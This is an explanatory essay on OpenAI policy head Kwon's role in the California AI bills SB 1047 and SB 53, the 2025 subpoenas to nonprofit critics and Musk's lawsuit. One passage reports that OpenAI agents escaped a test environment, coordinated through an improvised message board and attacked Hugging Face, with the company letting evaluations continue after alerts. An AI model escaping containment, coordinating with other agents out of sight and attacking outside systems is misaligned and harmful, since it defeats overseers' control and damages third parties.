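Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, also answered in a letter to Newsom and legislative leaders. Kokotajlo was free to criticise OpenAI because he had refused to sign its exit agreement. The researchers wrote that they had resigned because they lost trust that the company would develop its systems safely and honestly, and that its opposition to SB 1047 disappointed but did not surprise them. They said Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. They added that California could not wait for Congress, which could still override the state's law if it passed its own. OpenAI responded that they had mischaracterised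 its position.

The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair, since someone can sincerely want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. But their point about Congress is a good answer to Kwon's first premise. If a federal law could later replace SB 1047, passing the bill would not have prevented the outcome he wanted.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September, as Kwon had wanted, but he did not adopt Kwon's main argument. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

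Kwon has since cited the episode as evidence of OpenAI's tolerance of dissent. In an October 2025 post, which thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes at length, he wrote that employees were free to express their views on regulation "even if they disagree with the company, like during the 1047 debate". He attached an earlier post about OpenAI telling employees that they could sign a petition in support of the bill. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement supporting it.

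This is to OpenAI's credit, especially so soon after it dropped its lifetime ban on criticism by former employees. But permission to sign a petition only lets employees say that they support a law. Many of the facts that would persuade a legislator, such as how OpenAI tested a particular model, would still be confidential.

### SB 53 and the claim that OpenAI "did not oppose" it

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The law requires certain developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report when they deploy or substantially modify a model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and share assessments of catastrophic risk (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Unlike SB 1047, the law does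 not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

While legislators were still negotiating, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office to urge California to treat a company as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's AI Code of Practice. This voluntary code helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

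OpenAI would have benefited immediately from the proposal. Kwon noted in October that it was one of the first to sign the EU code and one of a few companies still testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Under a broad version of the proposal, OpenAI could have cited these commitments and had no further obligations to California.

The public's loss would have depended on which commitment could replace SB 53. The EU code covers much of the same ground, including a safety framework and reports of serious incidents, but companies send most of that material to EU officials and need not publish it in full. A testing agreement with CAISI covers far less. It gives federal experts access to models but does not by itself require a company to publish its safety framework or tell California about an incident. SB 53 requires OpenAI to tell the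 state if one of its models causes a serious accident during testing. Under the broad version of OpenAI's proposal, signing the federal agreement might have satisfied that requirement.

Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025 without such a general exemption. The final law lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard only for incident reports. Lehane, the global affairs chief, then wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill. Nathan Calvin said he laughed out loud at this. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that worked on SB 53 and that OpenAI had subpoenaed for, among other things, its documents on the bill. He described OpenAI's letter as an attempt to "gut the bill".

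Kwon replied to Calvin on October 10: "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards." He repeated in a later post that OpenAI had not opposed the bill.

Read literally, this is defensible. In lobbying, opposing a bill usually means asking legislators to reject it or the governor to veto it. Kwon had done that in writing with SB 1047, but on SB 53 OpenAI asked for an amendment. Companies that work in many jurisdictions also have a legitimate interest in not writing several versions of the same report, and California would lose little by accepting a report that was just as detailed and public.

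Thezvi told Kwon bluntly that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and called the letter to Newsom bad-faith lobbying. This criticism focuses on what the amendment would have done. By asking for an exemption that it and its main competitors already qualify for, a company can leave a law in place while removing most of its effect.

The critics have the stronger case, though they overstate it when they say OpenAI opposed the bill outright. "Comments for harmonization" is a poor description of a request that could have replaced public duties with a voluntary federal agreement. A harmonising amendment would have accepted another report in place of California's only if the two contained the same information. Kwon's claim is accurate about OpenAI's formal position but misleading about what it wanted. The letter was OpenAI's, so he is personally responsible only for how he described it afterwards.

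### Kwon's policy work in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that Dean Ball would join on July 6 to lead a new policy team, Strategic Futures, and report to Kwon (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Ball had been a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The team is to study the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI companies, governments and society should relate to one another.

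Ball was also a prominent critic of SB 1047, so Kwon chose, or at least accepted, someone who shared his view of that bill. The appointment is little evidence of what Kwon thinks now, because the research team's brief allows it either to change its employer's mind or to supply arguments for positions already taken.

Kwon's 2024 letter is still the clearest statement under his own name on federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. In it he asked for federal rules instead of state ones, which is close to preemption, but he did not specify which state laws Congress should override. Lehane went further in October 2025, backing a single federal approach over "a patchwork of state laws". By September 2026, Lehane was pursuing common rules through the states in his "reverse federalism" campaign. Curi reported that OpenAI had influenced the AI transparency laws of California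 and New York.

The company still wants uniform rules, but its tactics have changed a lot since Kwon's letter, which treated state regulation as the problem. Kwon oversees policy and may well support the campaign, but the campaign is Lehane's. Kwon also previewed a company policy post for employees in June 2026, which does not mean that the views in it are his own.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's statements about its agent incidents. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representative Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI questions on August 10, and it replied on August 31. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in an answer addressed to Altman. He did not say who had signed OpenAI's reply, so it cannot be credited to Kwon.

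Casar wrote that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. He cited reports that included an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the company let the evaluations continue. Casar objected that outside investigators had received only six days of supervised access and could not examine events after July 13. He wanted to know whether OpenAI would keep pursuing recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, before it had safeguards against a recurrence. He wrote that the company's reply did not address this question.

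Another of his questions resembles the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Casar asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework (its internal rules for dangerous capabilities), who had made the decision and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before testing began. A full answer would also show whether Kwon, whose Stanford biography lists risk among his responsibilities, has any part in such decisions.

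## The 2025 subpoenas to Encode and other nonprofit critics

Kwon said that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 while defending subpoenas the company had sent to nonprofit critics of its restructuring. These were third-party subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the lawsuit. OpenAI issued them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, and said it wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was funding the critics. Several of the demands were not limited to funding from Musk or other competitors.

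### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left after the other founders refused to give him more control. In August 2024 he sued in federal court in California, alleging that Altman and Brockman had exploited his altruism to get his money. He argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission by taking billions from Microsoft and creating a for-profit arm, and he wanted to stop its restructuring. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied a preliminary injunction against it in March 2025.

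In February 2025, Musk and other investors had also offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. In counterclaims filed that April, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "fake takeover bid" meant to disrupt its future, and asked the court to forbid further attacks. Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims proceed in August, as Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported.

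The counterclaims gave OpenAI its best legal reason for the subpoenas. A nonprofit's funding has little to do with whether Altman and Brockman broke promises to Musk, but it could matter to whether Musk was running a campaign of harassment. OpenAI also had evidence that he had looked for allies. *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that, according to court filings, Musk had approached Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about financing the bid. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent.

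### How a third-party subpoena works

Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party's lawyers can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, but they must take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense. The recipient usually has 14 days to object in writing. An objection suspends the duty to hand over documents, and the party that wants them must then ask a court to order the recipient to produce them. The recipient can also ask a court to quash the subpoena.

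Kwon wrote that subpoenas do not "carry penalties". Receiving one carries no penalty, but a court can hold someone in contempt for ignoring one without an adequate excuse, so even a group with nothing to hide needs legal advice.

Associational privilege gives advocacy groups further protection. The First Amendment protects people's freedom to organise around a cause, and some will stay away if an opponent can read the donor list or internal emails. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court for the western states considered a demand for internal messages from the campaign for California's ban on same-sex marriage. The court ruled that if a group shows that disclosure would probably deter people from taking part, the other side must show that the material is highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored and that it cannot get the information elsewhere. The ruling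 concerned internal messages, so Encode's emails to a legislator's office would probably get less protection than its strategy notes.

### Who received subpoenas

At least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by October 20, 2025, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They were Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

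OpenAI served Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with subpoenas in early August. On August 19 a process server went to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston was in California and received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the organisation. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, received a personal subpoena in August, and the institute received its own on October 2.

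Encode had taken a small part in the case by filing an amicus brief, which lets an outsider inform the court without joining the case. The brief addressed whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest. The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had filed no such brief, according to Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee whose posts thezvi reproduces. Page is not neutral, since he had worked with several of the groups on an open letter against the restructuring. But his claim about the briefs is easy to check, and Kwon did not mention one when he later explained the subpoena to the Midas Project.

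OpenAI's grounds for suspecting Musk's involvement varied a lot. FLI had received $10 million from him in 2015. The evidence about CANI was much weaker. Its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which OpenAI took as a possible link to Musk's car company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

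### The nine requests to Calvin

Kwon published the full list of requests on October 10, 2025, so that people could judge "what this was really focused on".

| No. | Documents requested | Limited to Musk, other named parties or a bid? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Musk's involvement in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Involvement of Musk, FLI, Meta or Zuckerberg in Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
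| 3 | Communications with those same parties about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 4 | Actual or possible donations, loans or investments from Musk, direct or indirect | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | No |
| 7 | SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI about the restructuring | Yes |
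| 9 | The February 2025 offer, or any other bid for OpenAI | Yes, to bids |

In response to the requests about Musk, Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. Even thezvi, who is scathing about the subpoena as a whole, did not fault OpenAI for request no. 4.

There is also a case for request no. 5, because a competitor could route money through another organisation, and OpenAI might not recognise the intermediary without seeing the whole list of funders. The burden might also have been small, since the request asked only for documents "sufficient to show" the funders, and a single spreadsheet could have been enough. But no. 4 already covered indirect gifts from Musk, and no. 5 would have exposed every donor who had nothing to do with him. OpenAI could have proposed that only its outside lawyers see the list, or asked Encode for a sworn statement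 that no competitor had funded it.

Request no. 6 is harder to justify. OpenAI already had its own governance records, so the main new material would have been its critics' discussions of them. In August 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still deciding whether to let the restructuring proceed. Read literally, the request covered anything Encode had written to their offices and Encode's own notes on what to argue next.

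Request no. 7 asked for "all" documents and communications about SB 53, "including" any that showed coordination with Musk, so it was not limited to Musk. OpenAI made the request while the legislature was considering the bill and OpenAI was seeking an exemption from it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the request could cover messages from former OpenAI employees about a bill that protects whistleblowers. OpenAI might then have obtained conversations that its former employees had with Encode in confidence.

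Kwon suggested that recipients without relevant information could "simply respond that way". Encode could give that answer to the requests about Musk, but it had worked on SB 53 and criticised the restructuring, so it clearly had documents covered by requests 6 and 7.

Johnston's subpoena was similar but did not mention SB 53. It asked the Midas Project to identify all its funders and hand over everything it had about OpenAI's governance and about potential investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. The Midas Project had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it", Johnston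 told Field; the group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before.

### Kwon's defence

Kwon argued that Encode had inserted itself into active litigation and was therefore "subject to standard legal processes". Page replied that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party, and that it is highly unusual to subpoena a group for filing one. He noted that Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief in the case, and he joked that her subpoena must be on its way. Page is right that the brief did not make Encode a party, but parties can subpoena anyone who has relevant evidence. Although the brief gave OpenAI a reason to notice Encode, it did not make Encode's lobbying on SB 53 relevant to Musk's claims.

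This argument also did not apply to groups that had filed nothing. In a second post, Kwon said that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. By that reasoning, public criticism of the restructuring was enough to justify a subpoena.

He had a stronger case when he complained that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Page answered that the amicus brief included information about who had paid for Encode's work on the case. But a group can disclose who paid for a brief without naming all its donors, so Kwon's complaint may have been accurate. It is still a weak basis for a subpoena, because there is no general legal right to know who funds one's critics.

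Kwon was most concerned that a competitor might be behind the criticism. He found it odd that "a safety policy organization" would side with Musk. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had similarly told the San Francisco Standard that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders, who might hold stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars. Page accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to evidence about harassment by Musk, if its requests were narrow and well-founded.

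But critics of the restructuring had their own reasons to oppose it, fearing that the nonprofit would lose control of the company and much of its financial stake in it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote that most people working on AI safety were sceptical of the for-profit transition. Page added that Encode, the Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had all publicly criticised Musk. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives, months before its subpoena, that it had no relationship with him. Agreeing with Musk on this one issue was therefore poor evidence that he was involved. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the funding question was relevant to the lawsuit.

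Kwon defended request no. 7 by saying that "all" documents is standard language, which each side's lawyers then negotiate down. Civil discovery often does work this way, which could explain the word "all" but not the choice of subject. LASST's subpoena reportedly covered SB 1047 and AB 501, a bill that might have barred the for-profit conversion, while Johnston's mentioned no bill. Someone had evidently adapted the requests to what each group had been lobbying for.

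The requests may have been the work of outside lawyers whom OpenAI did not supervise closely. The journalist Timothy Lee thought this plausible, though not obviously better. He had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. No published account says who drafted the requests or whether Kwon or Chang approved them. Kwon's responsibility is clearer from October 10, because he had the full text and called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation".

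### How OpenAI served Calvin and handled his objection

Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Kwon replied that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that, as he understood it, the server had called Calvin ahead to arrange a time. He wrote that it "should not have been a surprise". Calvin told Field that he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

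Kwon and Calvin disagree about the warning, and no record of the call is public. Kwon was relaying what others had told him, while Calvin was describing what he had experienced himself. The use of a deputy is the least important part of the dispute, since someone has to deliver a subpoena by hand, and a deputy working a second job is an ordinary, if alarming, choice. Calvin's better complaint was that OpenAI had already subpoenaed Encode at its corporate address and did not need to pursue him personally for texts and emails as well.

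Their accounts of the objection are easier to reconcile. Calvin said that Encode objected in writing, refused to produce its private communications and never got a reply. Kwon said that lawyers for both sides had civil exchanges, in which Calvin's counsel denied having some materials and refused to respond to other requests, and added, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." Both accounts could be true if the exchanges took place before or alongside the objection and OpenAI then did not pursue the matter.

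If so, the negotiation to narrow request no. 7 never finished. OpenAI could have offered to withdraw the request or asked a court to enforce it. Because OpenAI stayed silent, Encode avoided a court fight but spent weeks unsure whether one was coming.

### The cost to the recipients and dissent inside OpenAI

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Grimmelmann told Field that searching records and answering the requests would be expensive, and that a motion to quash would cost about as much. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

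Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for, but every insurer he later approached for legal insurance turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable", he said. For a watchdog that publishes critical reports about large companies, the lack of insurance may be a more lasting problem than the subpoena.

OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, criticised the company on the day Calvin went public. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Achiam took no position on SB 53 and agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but he thought OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight him with. He compared the episode to the exit agreements, which he considered the company's most significant crisis. He wrote that OpenAI had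 recognised that mistake and corrected it, and that the lesson was that it could lose people's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy".

Kwon had helped to make that correction in 2024, when he said the company was sorry. He did not apologise this time.

### The August 2025 limits on discovery

OpenAI's demands had already drawn objections in court. It had asked the court to order Meta to produce documents about Musk's bid and any restructuring of OpenAI. Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk and his company xAI. Musk's lawyers said OpenAI had already done so and called its "expansive discovery" irrelevant to that phase of the case, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

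At the end of August, a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery into the bid and any role of Meta or Zuckerberg had to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The court had earlier allowed some of this discovery but reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

Calvin described the ruling as a rebuke of OpenAI's conduct in discovery generally. As far as published accounts show, it did not decide whether his own subpoena was valid, but it did weaken the requests about the bid and about Meta, at least temporarily. Yet FLI received its subpoena on October 2, about a month after the ruling, and Kwon wrote eight days later that discovery was closed. That left FLI very little time for the kind of negotiation Kwon described as normal.

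Kwon cited no evidence in his posts that Musk had funded Encode or the Midas Project, and he acknowledged that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. His remark that discovery had closed implies that OpenAI never enforced the subpoena to Calvin. It is unclear whether OpenAI went to court against any other recipient.

### The restructuring and Kwon's letter to the attorneys general

The attorneys general allowed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, less than three weeks after Kwon's first post. Under the terms they negotiated, the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

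These terms addressed some of the critics' concerns about control. They did less to separate the foundation from the company, because all but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

On April 6, 2026, three weeks before Musk's case went to trial, Kwon wrote to Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. He urged them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported. He accused Musk of repeatedly trying to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain and of coordinating with Zuckerberg. OpenAI also warned that the more than $100 billion in damages Musk wanted would cripple the nonprofit. Bonta said his office was reviewing the letter, according to Particle News.

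Kwon was asking for help from officials who had their own reasons to defend the restructuring. In a passage The American Bazaar quoted, he told them Musk's filings suggested their offices "did not thoroughly investigate" it. The accusation about Zuckerberg may also have gone further than the evidence, because the 2025 filings showed that Musk had approached him but not that Zuckerberg had agreed to anything. Still, complaining to regulators about Musk was a more direct way to pursue this suspicion than demanding the emails of small nonprofits.

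### The 2026 verdict

Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of the 26 claims in his 2024 complaint: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had come without conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding immediately, saying she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". A related claim against Microsoft also failed. Because they found the suit late, the jurors did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved improperly by hiring away its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

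The verdict was a clear win for OpenAI's lawyers, but it does not show that the subpoenas were justified. The winning defence depended on when Musk knew enough to sue, which had nothing to do with Encode's donors or its emails about SB 53. The jury also did not decide whether the restructuring was proper. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer, told Axios that the case left open how freely a nonprofit can restructure after making commitments to donors and the public (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, 2026).

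Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, calling the outcome a precedent "to loot charities". The appeal will probably be difficult, since appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported this one.
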